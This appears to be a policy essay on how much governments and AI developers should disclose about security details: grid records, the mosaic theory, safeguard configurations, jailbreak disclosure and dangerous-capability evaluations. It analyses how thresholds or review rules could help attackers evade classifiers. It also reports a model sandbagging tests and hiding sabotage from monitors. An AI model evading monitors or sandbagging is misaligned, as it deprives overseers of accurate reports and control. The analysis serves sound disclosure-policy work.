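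It is also much easier to withhold the last piece than to recover pieces that have already been published. Under the executive order, an agency may classify an unpublished document even after somebody has requested it. Once the agency has declassified and released a document, it can reclassify that document only if, among other conditions, the information can reasonably be recovered without drawing attention to it. That will rarely be possible for a page on the internet.

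### Thirty thousand records and one name

In 2016 a vendor exposed some 30,000 records about an American utility's computer systems on the internet for more than two months, apparently sparing intruders the work of collecting the information themselves. The utility reported the problem itself, according to The National Law Review. In 2018 it agreed to a $2.7 million penalty, which E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* describes as the largest public penalty of its kind until 2019.

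If a typical record gave only one device's name and address, it would probably be exempt on its own under the current definition. An intruder with all 30,000 records could have searched them for the few devices worth attacking. But the case didn't test the exemption, because the utility had violated an older standard, CIP-003-3. The penalty was also for failing to protect the records, so it isn't evidence of how much they would have helped an attacker.

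The regulators then had to decide whether to name the utility. A company's name is usually harmless, but the public notice described what had gone wrong, and a reader with both would know whose systems to examine. FERC and NERC called the company an "Unidentified Registered Entity". Mabee (2019), who campaigns for grid security, complained in his *Letter to Senate Energy Committee* that officials had rejected his freedom-of-information request for the name. The Wall Street Journal identified the company as Pacific Gas and Electric in August 2018.

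Industry groups wanted more secrecy, arguing that transparency "can benefit malicious actors". According to Utility Dive, the staff of FERC and NERC agreed in 2020 and decided to treat filings about violations of the cyber security standards as CEII. NERC would no longer post even redacted versions. Before the change, readers could usually study what had gone wrong without knowing where. Now an engineer at another utility can't learn from the filing how to avoid the same mistake.

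### A dangerous map from public sources

Each of those records had an owner who could have protected it. By contrast, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, got all the information for his map from public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. The map showed the business and industrial sectors of the American economy with the country's fibre-optic network laid over them.

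Blumenfeld (2003) reported on Gorman's dissertation for the Washington Post that July, in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*. According to Neowin's *US Security Compromised by Grad Student?*, Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see who had communication lines running into it, or work out where to cut a cable trench between Kansas and Colorado for the greatest effect. One of his professors had called the dissertation "tedious and unimportant", according to Techdirt's *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (2003). A Homeland Security official called it "a cookbook" for exploiting the weaknesses of the country's infrastructure, Fox News reported, and some people in government wanted to classify it.

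They would have had trouble doing so, because a student's own research from public websites would not normally count as government information, and the born-secret rule covers only nuclear data.

Whether the map deserved protection depends partly on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service could have collected the same pages and hired its own analysts, so the finished map might have saved it some months. A vandal with hedge clippers could not have done that work, so the map would have been far more useful to him than the web pages. The map also had a legitimate use, since a bank that pays two companies for separate lines would want to know whether both run through the same trench. The official's "cookbook" remark shows that the map alarmed him, but a test of what somebody could do with it would be much stronger evidence.

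A rule that applies to whoever holds a document can't do much about this kind of aggregation. Each website's owner would have correctly concluded that his page added almost nothing. By the time anyone saw the danger, only Gorman's dissertation was left to protect, and that would have worked only until somebody else did the same research.

### The mosaic argument and Pozen's critique

Government lawyers cite aggregation risk to refuse freedom-of-information requests. They argue that a harmless-looking record is one tile in a mosaic and that an adversary may hold the others. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the fact that small pieces can become significant in combination, which hardly anyone disputes, from the contested question of what this entitles the government to withhold.

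American courts have mostly accepted the argument. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act quotes the Supreme Court's view that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to someone with a broad view. The guide also cites a persuasive example from 2017, in which the State Department argued that someone who knew American diplomacy well could predict which country was missing from a gap in an alphabetical list. If a list runs from France to Germany with one gap, the missing country must be Gabon, the Gambia or Georgia, and a specialist could probably tell which.

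In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised the courts' approach in an article for the *Yale Law Journal*. In a WNYC Studios interview, *Sum of Its Parts*, he objected that the argument has no natural limit, since any fact might become more dangerous alongside some other fact. He also said that a requester can hardly ever rebut it, because the government refers to unknown adversaries who might use the information in unknown ways, and nobody can prove that no such adversary exists. Pozen thought this made the argument attractive to agencies that knew their other reasons were weak.

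His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After 11 September 2001, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public because it thought details from them might help terrorists. A divided appeal court allowed this in October 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Deportation Hearings Are Upheld*. The Nation's *Letter From Newark* recounts that the chief judge called the FBI's reasoning "speculative" and "impossible to weigh objectively" but deferred to it anyway. The closure kept details from newspaper readers more reliably than from the people the government feared. The Nation's reporter found that a detainee's lawyer could legally leave the courtroom and tell the reporter everything that had happened, and that other detainees, whom the government treated as possible terrorists, sat in the courtroom listening.

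When Pozen spoke, he knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the mosaic argument had failed. A reporter named Gerstein had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used a type of search warrant that lets agents delay telling the target. The court examined the claim that criminals could adapt to the figures and rejected it. But in 2004 another court had accepted a similar claim about FBI statistics. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases whatever it argues, so its record with the mosaic argument is weaker evidence against that argument than it looks.

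The government's main reply is that it has to act before anything goes wrong. The Department of Justice's *DOJ Reply in Support of Summary Judgment and Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2002), a brief in a dispute over records about terrorism detainees, argues that the exemption it relies on exists "to prevent harm before it occurs" and that fragments which look innocent may be critical "to a trained eye". On this view, if a judge demanded proof that an adversary had the other fragments, the government might get that proof only after an attack. Officials who study adversaries are also better placed than a judge to recognise a useful fragment.

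Both points are fair. But an expert who can see what a fragment reveals should also be able to explain it, so expertise is a poor reason to excuse an agency from explaining. Pozen accepted that courts should defer to plausible claims and objected only to courts giving up review altogether.

### Requiring the other pieces

One possible limit is to accept the mosaic argument only from officials who can name the other pieces, show that an adversary has them or could get them, and state what the adversary could infer from the combination. The State Department's argument about the alphabetical list easily meets this test, because the other pieces are the neighbouring names and the alphabet, and the inference is the missing country. The argument for closing every hearing in a class fails, because nobody could have named the pieces that would come out of future hearings.

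Another appeals court came close to this position in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, which concerned the same policy. It found that the government had offered "no persuasive argument" for why it couldn't address its concerns case by case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002). The compilation clause supports the same position, since an official who classifies a compilation has to know what relationship it reveals.

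Under a limit of this kind, officials would sometimes release a dangerous item because they may not know about a piece an adversary already holds. That risk is probably acceptable for most records, but it may not be where the worst outcome is a catastrophe. In those cases, legislators would do better to protect the whole category openly. Everyone could then see how much the category covered, whereas officials using an unlimited mosaic argument can withhold just as much without anybody having decided that they should.

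The explanation for withholding an item may also be as sensitive as the item itself, since it tells the reader how to combine the pieces. A judge can read such an explanation in private. But no judge reviews an AI developer's decision to withhold one detail of a capability test because of what that detail adds to three published ones, so somebody else would have to check the developer's explanation.

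### What language models change

The brochure and the slide are dangerous together only if an attacker finds both. Suppose both are public but hard to find, and one attacker in ten finds the pair while the rest find neither. The average chance of success is then 2.9 per cent. If attackers search with a language model and eight in ten find the pair, the average rises to 16.2 per cent, although the company has published nothing new.

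Secrecy about compilations has often relied on the effort of compiling them. Quist considered a rule that would protect a compilation solely because it took substantial effort to make, and he mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. He rejected the rule because it would have covered work that needed no expertise. Cheap models would also undermine it, because clerical work of that kind is the easiest for them to do. Gorman's map would be harder for a model to reproduce, because he also had to judge which cables mattered.

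An attacker may also be able to use a model to guess the piece the company withheld. Suppose an attacker who has only the brochure can work out the login method this way half of the time, and loses nothing by guessing wrong. His chance of success with the brochure alone is then 11 per cent, halfway between 2 and 20. The brochure now adds 10 points instead of 1, so it fails the 5-point test even if the slide never gets out. An item can therefore lose its exemption because models have improved, even if no one has released any more information.

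Klein (2024), a former chair of the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, argues in *AI and Declassification* that a model might be able to guess the redacted words in government documents. Officials usually cover secret words with a box, which leaves the surrounding text as a clue and shows how long the missing passage is. A model might also learn from small habits in how officials write about certain programmes. It would learn most from documents that exist in both redacted and full versions, and rival governments probably have some of those, through theft and later releases. Most guesses may be wrong, but Klein thinks a few good ones would justify the effort, because an analyst can discard the others.

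Klein's article warns of the danger but includes no test of how often a model guesses correctly. GAO's 2026 tests also didn't measure how well models combine scattered facts. Models have become much more capable since Klein wrote, which makes the danger more plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

Models also help the people who decide what to release. The US State Department trained its own models on past decisions by human reviewers, and by August 2024 the models had reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables, according to Klein. This is evidence that models can speed up review, but not that they catch dangerous combinations. If the human reviewers mostly judged cables one at a time, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same.

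Checking combinations is a much larger task than checking single items. A company with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs to consider, which would take one person about four working years at a minute per pair, and more than 166 million sets of three. A model could get through the pairs, and perhaps the more promising sets of three, but the company would still be checking mainly its own files, while an attacker can also use information stolen or bought elsewhere.

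The company does have the advantage of knowing the right answer, so it can check a model's guesses. Klein recommends that agencies test planned releases by having models try to infer the hidden text. A company could give a model all the relevant public information and count how often the model correctly guesses a withheld setting, then add the paragraph it wants to publish and count again. In a hypothetical case where the model succeeds 5 times in 100 without the paragraph and 40 times in 100 with it, the paragraph reveals a lot. This test is far better than relying on an official's impression, although it measures how well a model can guess a secret rather than an attacker's chance of success.

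How a company redacts also matters. Two Canadian oversight bodies replace secret passages with a short description in square brackets, such as "a specific document", so the reader can't tell how long the removed passage was. The drawback is that the public has to trust whoever wrote the description, because it no longer sees the original text with gaps in it. Klein would have the document's authors write the description, not the agency that wants the passage removed.

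Any such test covers only the models available at the time, and Klein notes that something safe to release today may not be safe against next year's models. A company can repeat the test on documents it hasn't released, but it can't undo publication, so it should probably set a stricter limit for publishing than its test results suggest.

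## Safeguard configurations: which details help an attacker

A developer that explains its safeguards to the public has to decide how much detail to give. It could say only that it blocks help with biological weapons. It could add that a classifier does the blocking, that the classifier stopped 98 per cent of attacks in a test, or that it blocks any answer scoring above 0.7 for danger (these figures are invented). Each added detail makes the safeguard easier for customers to judge, but some may also help an attacker get past it.

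The electricity grid's rule is a useful guide because it exempts policy statements but protects detailed configurations. By that standard, a developer can publish the statement about biological weapons but should probably withhold the score of 0.7. The description of the classifier and the 98 per cent figure are harder to categorise, because both are more specific than a policy but neither shows where the classifier fails.

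### Six kinds of safeguard information

The table applies the three approaches to six kinds of information about a deployed AI model's safeguards. The results are not an existing rule. The category control is hypothetical and keeps everything about safeguards secret.

| Kind of information | Attack-based test | Category control | Disclosure by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a measure exists | Publish, since an attacker finds out when it blocks him | Withhold, though blocked users already know | Publish |
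| General design | Usually publish, since it shows what an attacker faces but not where it fails | Withhold, so customers can't compare products | Publish |
| Measured effectiveness | Publish overall rates, but not which techniques succeed | Withhold, so outsiders can't judge the developer's claims | Publish overall rates; the developer has a specific reason to withhold the techniques |
| Exact settings and thresholds | Withhold if the setting could help someone avoid detection or rehearse an attack | Withhold, without judging the setting | Publish, unless the developer can show that this setting helps an attacker |
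| Known unrepaired weaknesses | Withhold the method until a repair is in place | Withhold, with no end date | Publish that the weakness exists; withhold the method for a limited time |
| Access credentials | Withhold, since a thief may need nothing else | Withhold | Withhold, since the danger is obvious and the public has no use for them |

The attack-based test and disclosure by default differ most over exact settings, and settings that look alike can help an attacker to very different degrees. The classifier's threshold of 0.7 is almost useless on its own, because an attacker can't see how the classifier scores his requests. He would also need a copy of the classifier to test them in private. But if the developer reviews any account that has five blocked requests in a day, an attacker who knows that number can avoid review by stopping at four. A rule that protected all thresholds would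 treat the two numbers alike, even though the second is far more useful on its own.

A monitor that reviews conversations afterwards may be an exception to the rule of publishing that a measure exists. Users never notice it, so it may catch more people if they don't know about it, although announcing it may deter some of them.

Access credentials are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, since the developer can replace a stolen one. Some are unusually valuable because a thief could use them to get answers that classifiers would otherwise block, without knowing anything about the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company lets vetted customers use models whose answers its classifiers don't block, and it pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly from those customers.

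### Where the comparison with the grid fails

An intruder can't safely rehearse against a substation, whereas anyone probing a model usually risks only an account.

Anthropic measured the effort in a public challenge, using an earlier version of its classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Partial success was fairly common, but complete success took a skilled person more than a working week, which is still less effort than breaking into a power company. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed might be weaker, because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests.

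An attacker can learn some of what a developer withholds by probing the system, so secrecy helps less here than it would on the grid. When a safeguard blocks a request, though, the attacker learns that something stopped him, but not necessarily which measure it was or how close he came to getting past it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, released in September 2026. Much of the company's own testing used the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal policies behind its safeguards, neither of which outsiders have. OpenAI says this access made weaknesses easier to find, but doesn't say by how much. One part of the automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. Without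 a matching search done without this access, nobody can tell how many hours it saved, or whether the savings came from the policies or the chain of thought.

A developer could measure how much a safeguard configuration helps an attacker by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and showing only one of them the configuration. If the informed team took 10 hours and the other took 50, the configuration would save an attacker 40 hours. A developer would need this sort of measurement to apply anything like the nuclear threshold.

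Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it get past OpenAI's policies and leave the model able to do the task well. This suggests that partial knowledge of the safeguards isn't enough by itself to find one. But OpenAI set the criteria, and its own searches found new jailbreaks. It says it has added protections against them.

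The grid comparison also fails because one weakness can be exploited more widely in an AI model. A stolen firewall configuration exposes one company's network, and an intruder has to start again to attack a second company. Anyone who learns a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on most questions in a subject, can use it against the same model. The danger therefore spreads faster than on the grid, but it may end sooner because the developer can repair the weakness for everyone at once.

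In May 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It still judged its safeguards sufficient, partly because it assumed that someone making a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked for only a day or two wouldn't help much. Anthropic accepts that it can be less sure of its protection if a short period of help is enough.

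### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Both companies apply a loose attack-based test when they edit these documents. Anthropic says it removed proprietary information, "information that could enable threat actors", and unfinished analysis from the public version of its report. OpenAI's published summary of an internal safeguards report leaves out, among other things, "information potentially useful to attackers". OpenAI's wording is very close to FERC's "could be useful".

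Such a loose test would let the companies withhold nearly everything, yet they publish a good deal about the general design of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about dangerous subjects and a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block an answer. An attacker who reads this learns that there are several layers of protection, but not what would get through them.

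Developers also publish measurements of how well their safeguards work, though the figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker learns that about one attempt in twelve succeeded, but not which ones. This is not the product's failure rate, because the tests left out the classifiers that surround the model in normal use and took their prompts from attacks designed to defeat earlier models.

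Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of one public set of test questions and all the questions from an internal trial about planning an attack. The public set excludes the questions most directly related to the attacks Anthropic worries about, so the lower figure is less alarming than it looks. Publishing such a figure without explanation can mislead the public even when an attacker would learn little from it, which is a reason to publish the explanation too.

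Exact settings are mostly missing. OpenAI says it set one monitor's thresholds to be "conservative" but doesn't give them. Anthropic's report gives block rates but not the scores at which the classifiers act.

OpenAI is more open about where that monitor runs. The monitor is meant to detect when the model, working as an agent, goes beyond what the user asked. OpenAI names a product interface on which the monitor doesn't run and a type of request on which it can't pause the agent automatically. These details are closer to configuration than to policy, but customers need them to choose how to connect to the model. They might help a misaligned model, but a human attacker gains little from them because a separate system looks for misuse by people.

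Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the detailed attack scenarios it designed its safeguards against. Anthropic says that publishing them might encourage attempts, and OpenAI showed its biological scenarios only to selected outsiders. Both decisions seem right under an attack-based test, because a realistic scenario gives an attacker part of a plan. Anthropic does publish its assumption that an attacker needs weeks of help, so readers can dispute its conclusion without seeing the scenario.

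OpenAI has also reported a weakness that it hasn't repaired. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade oversight, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called the decline serious and said that it would need to strengthen its monitoring. A criminal can do little with this information, but customers about to give Astra access to their systems have good reason to want it.

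### Safeguards on models that only staff can use

If only a developer's employees can use a model, neither outside attackers nor independent researchers can probe it. Attackers then have no easy substitute for a description of its safeguards, so keeping that description secret hinders them more than it would for a public model. However, outsiders also depend more on what the developer tells them.

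In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues ask developers to disclose which safety measures are in place and how they tested them, including whether they tried to make the model fool its monitors. They also ask for the model's scores on tests of misalignment and of how easy it is to monitor. For companies that won't answer every question, they list four priorities, including which measures exist, and which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond. They propose an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the model changes significantly.

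They admit that details of monitoring, stress tests and protection against theft could expose vulnerabilities, so they separate *alignment practices*, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. Publishing the principles a company trains a model to follow will generally not reveal a specific flaw, but describing a particular monitor might. This distinction fits the line the grid draws fairly well, because the principles resemble policy statements.

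However, the distinction doesn't settle what to publish about a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues list classifiers both among the measures a developer might disclose and among the details that could expose vulnerabilities. The two listings are consistent if a company may say that it uses a classifier but not how the classifier works. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact boundary between public and private information to developers until the risks are clearer.

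Descriptions of worrying behaviours are just as hard to divide into policy and configuration. "We look for attempts to copy model weights" is a policy statement, but the signs a monitor uses to recognise such an attempt are configuration. A misaligned model that saw those signs in its training data might learn to avoid showing them.

### Secrecy that ends with the repair

When Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, OpenAI followed the usual software practice of warning the maintainers before publishing details. It reported publicly that Astra had built working attacks, but withheld the product names and how the attacks worked because some systems might still be unpatched.

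The same practice suits many safeguard weaknesses, because developers can often fix them quickly. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but an attack that reveals a fundamental problem may take weeks or months to address. In one experiment, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing by date and used language models to write variations on the older half. Training a new classifier on those variations cut the success rate of the newer attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

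The experiment also shows that "repaired" needs a definition, because about 53 out of 10,000 such attacks would still succeed. The new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of one set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9 per cent. Anthropic could probably stop more attacks by refusing more harmless questions, so a repair is partly a choice about how many of those refusals to accept.

A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other companies' models, in which case publishing it would help attackers misuse those models. The developer should first tell those companies privately and give them time to act. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system might help developers agree on which jailbreaks to disclose privately before publishing.

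Time-limited secrecy also needs a deadline. Without one, a company could keep an embarrassing weakness quiet for years by calling it unrepaired. One possible rule would require the developer to tell a regulator at once, publish the existence and severity of the weakness within 30 days, and publish the method once the repair works. Thirty days is only an illustration, but it would be long enough for Anthropic's ordinary repairs. California's SB 53 is a partial precedent. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, a weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident.

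### When no repair exists

Some weaknesses will remain after any deadline for fixing them. OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning, which includes all of today's frontier models, will likely have some universal jailbreaks. A developer that must withhold each jailbreak method until there is a fix for it may end up withholding some permanently.

Software researchers sometimes publish an unpatched flaw because people who use the software can protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting a machine. This argument is much weaker for a flaw in a model's safeguards, because people outside the company can do very little about a stranger's use of its model. Publishing a way around the safeguards would mostly help attackers. It would also put pressure on the developer, but the developer would have no fix to release.

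The developer can still publish that the weakness exists and how much someone could do with it, and give the method only to people who can test it or limit the damage. Even this limited sharing carries some risk. In their earlier paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked knowledge of classifier weaknesses could help adversaries, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry what they know from one to another. They recommend precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of who opened which file.

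A developer can measure how much a weakness helps an attacker. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a jailbreak that an expert had found. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, and Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had made the model much less capable.

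A trial with groups of eight could miss a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result. But this kind of trial measures uplift directly, so if a larger one also found almost no benefit, there would be little reason to keep even the method secret.

If a trial found a large benefit, secrecy would only help for a while, because other people could find the method by probing. The developer would then have to restrict the capability itself. OpenAI planned to do this for Astra by opening advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers before other defenders. Governments and customers can press for such a restriction only if someone has told them that the weakness exists.

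## Dangerous-capability evaluations: what to publish and what to hold back

Customers and governments also need to know what harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure this, but the results can also help attackers. In an invented example, a developer tests its model on ten flaws hidden in an email server and ten hidden in software that controls factory machines. The model finds eight of the email server flaws but only one of the others. Publishing this result would give companies a reason to check their email servers first, but it would also show criminals that email servers are the better target.

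Redaction cannot separate these two uses, because both readers want the same fact. The decision is easier for safeguard settings, since few honest people need them.

If a model is on sale, a criminal can test it on software himself in a day or two, so a published evaluation saves him little time. Biology is different, because someone without a laboratory can't tell whether a model's advice about a pathogen is right. If he reads that experts graded such advice as accurate, he knows he can rely on it, which may help him more than any single answer.

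### Six layers of one evaluation

An evaluation has several layers, and an editor can publish some without the others.

| Layer | What an adversary gains | What other readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario: who attacks, and by what steps | Part of a plan, if the steps are realistic | They can't tell whether the test covers the danger that matters |
| Questions and answers | Any dangerous answers, and a list of the topics experts think matter | They can't check whether the questions are relevant or the answers correct |
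| Methods for drawing out the capability | A way to get better results from the same model | They can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
| Transcripts | Worked attempts, including mistakes to avoid | They can't check how the testers marked the answers |
| Scores | Which model to use, and for what | They can't compare models or follow a trend |
| Conclusion | Almost nothing | They don't know whether the developer considers its model dangerous |

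An evaluation's conclusion is the safest part to publish, but readers who see only the conclusion have to trust the developer. An expert could check it against the transcripts, but these are also the part most likely to contain something dangerous. A developer that publishes only the harmless parts therefore withholds most of the evidence for its claims.

Testers can tell readers a good deal about their methods without publishing them in full. Readers need to know how many attempts the testers allowed, whether they switched off the model's refusals, and whether they trained it further for the task. The number of attempts matters because if a model solves a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent. An attacker could not learn from these details which prompts had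 worked.

Transcripts are harder to replace. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether it booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Scores for hacking ability can also be misleading. If an agent fails because one of the tools in the test crashed, only someone who reads the transcript will see that the agent had nearly succeeded.

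Developers also have a non-security reason to keep test questions private. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the skill being tested. This is a good reason to withhold even harmless questions until the developer retires the test, but a developer that relies on it should say so.

### WMDP, a test built for publication

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity released in 2024, was designed to avoid some of these problems. Its questions test knowledge close to, but short of, the hazardous kind, because questions that asked directly how to make a weapon would have been dangerous to publish. The researchers also removed sensitive items before release.

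The method assumes that a model with the dangerous knowledge will also have closely related knowledge. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a model could answer many ordinary biology questions and still be no help with a weapon. Guessing also inflates the score. With four options per question, a model that could answer 60 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 70 per cent.

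Because the WMDP questions were public, other researchers could run the test on their own models and check one another's results. *The WMDP Benchmark* also uses the questions to test a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and researchers with other methods could compare theirs against it. A secret test would have been much less useful for such comparisons.

WMDP was a good solution for the models of its time, but a proxy like this works best while models still get many of the questions wrong. Once the leading models can answer nearly all of them, testers need questions closer to the hazardous material to tell those models apart, and such questions are harder to publish. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model can guide someone through weeks of practical work.

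Regulators could similarly grade each dataset used to train biological models by the capability it would add. They would train one model with the dataset and another without it, then give both the same test. For example, a dataset that raised the score from 40 to 41 per cent could be available to anyone, while one that raised it from 40 to 75 per cent could be available only to vetted laboratories.

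Such a grade would measure uplift directly, and it could catch a dull-looking table of measurements that a list of dangerous pathogens would omit. However, someone would have to build the more dangerous model to assign the grade. The grade could also become outdated as soon as another laboratory published a substitute for the data.

### What evaluators can see that the public can't

A developer can show the dangerous layers to a few outsiders and let them report on the rest. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for such evaluators:

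| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: study the internal states in full and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

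The information can include the training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

At AL2, evaluators might see internal values such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question 1 time in 1,000 and to another 1 time in 10, an evaluator who asks each question once will probably get a harmless answer to both. With the probabilities, the evaluator may be able to see that the second question is far riskier.

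More access helps evaluators avoid *false negatives*, which are dangerous capabilities that a test misses. More time helps them avoid false alarms too, since they can repeat a test and correct its faults. But they often get little time. For example, Apollo, a private evaluator, and the British government's testers had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each addition also gives an evaluator more to leak, including the details about pathogens and the model's design mentioned earlier. Evaluators often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a real cyberattack.

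The proposed remedies include non-disclosure agreements, written rules for each evaluation, background checks, and rooms on the company's premises where evaluators read documents under escort. An evaluator could read complete transcripts in such a room and publish a redacted account of them.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that precautions like these can likely contain the risks, and point out that other industries use them routinely. This routine use is good evidence that the precautions are practical but weaker evidence that they are sufficient, since a leaked transcript about a pathogen could do more harm than most leaked audit papers. A non-disclosure agreement can also stop an evaluator from publishing criticism, unless the contract protects the right to do so.

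### Thresholds that nobody has written down

A published score is of limited use if readers don't know what score would have made the developer stop. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), reviewers at SaferAI looked for commitments to such thresholds in the safety policies of 12 AI companies. They scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

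Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a much better policy was possible using only commitments that companies had already made. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The reviewers also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

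The assessment calls for companies to publish their risk models with potentially dangerous details redacted. A *risk model* sets out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm. For example, an attack might have four stages, with chances of success of 50, 10, 50 and 40 per cent. The attacker's chance of completing it is the product of these, 1 per cent. If an AI model raises the chance at the second stage from 10 to 40 per cent, the overall chance rises to 4 per cent.

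A company could redact what happens at that stage and still publish all the numbers. Readers could then see that the added danger comes entirely from one estimate, but they couldn't judge whether 40 per cent was reasonable without knowing what the attacker had to do. Someone with the full version would have to judge that for them.

Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out a company's *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining their risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The companies probably haven't decided on a figure, in which case a disclosure rule wouldn't produce one.

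The law may even discourage precision, because a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own.

### The unpublished American review framework

In 2026 the US government set up its own review of frontier models and kept even the rules secret. Officials had been considering one since at least the spring. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the president's order would have made the review mandatory, and a draft he rejected in May would have given the government 90 days for the review.

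President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to do two things:

1. Develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
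2. Design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Through it, a developer can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order also says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House had no plan to publish it.

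#### What reporters found out

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

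*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials wanted models submitted as close to launch as possible, and that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit theirs. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported the day before that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

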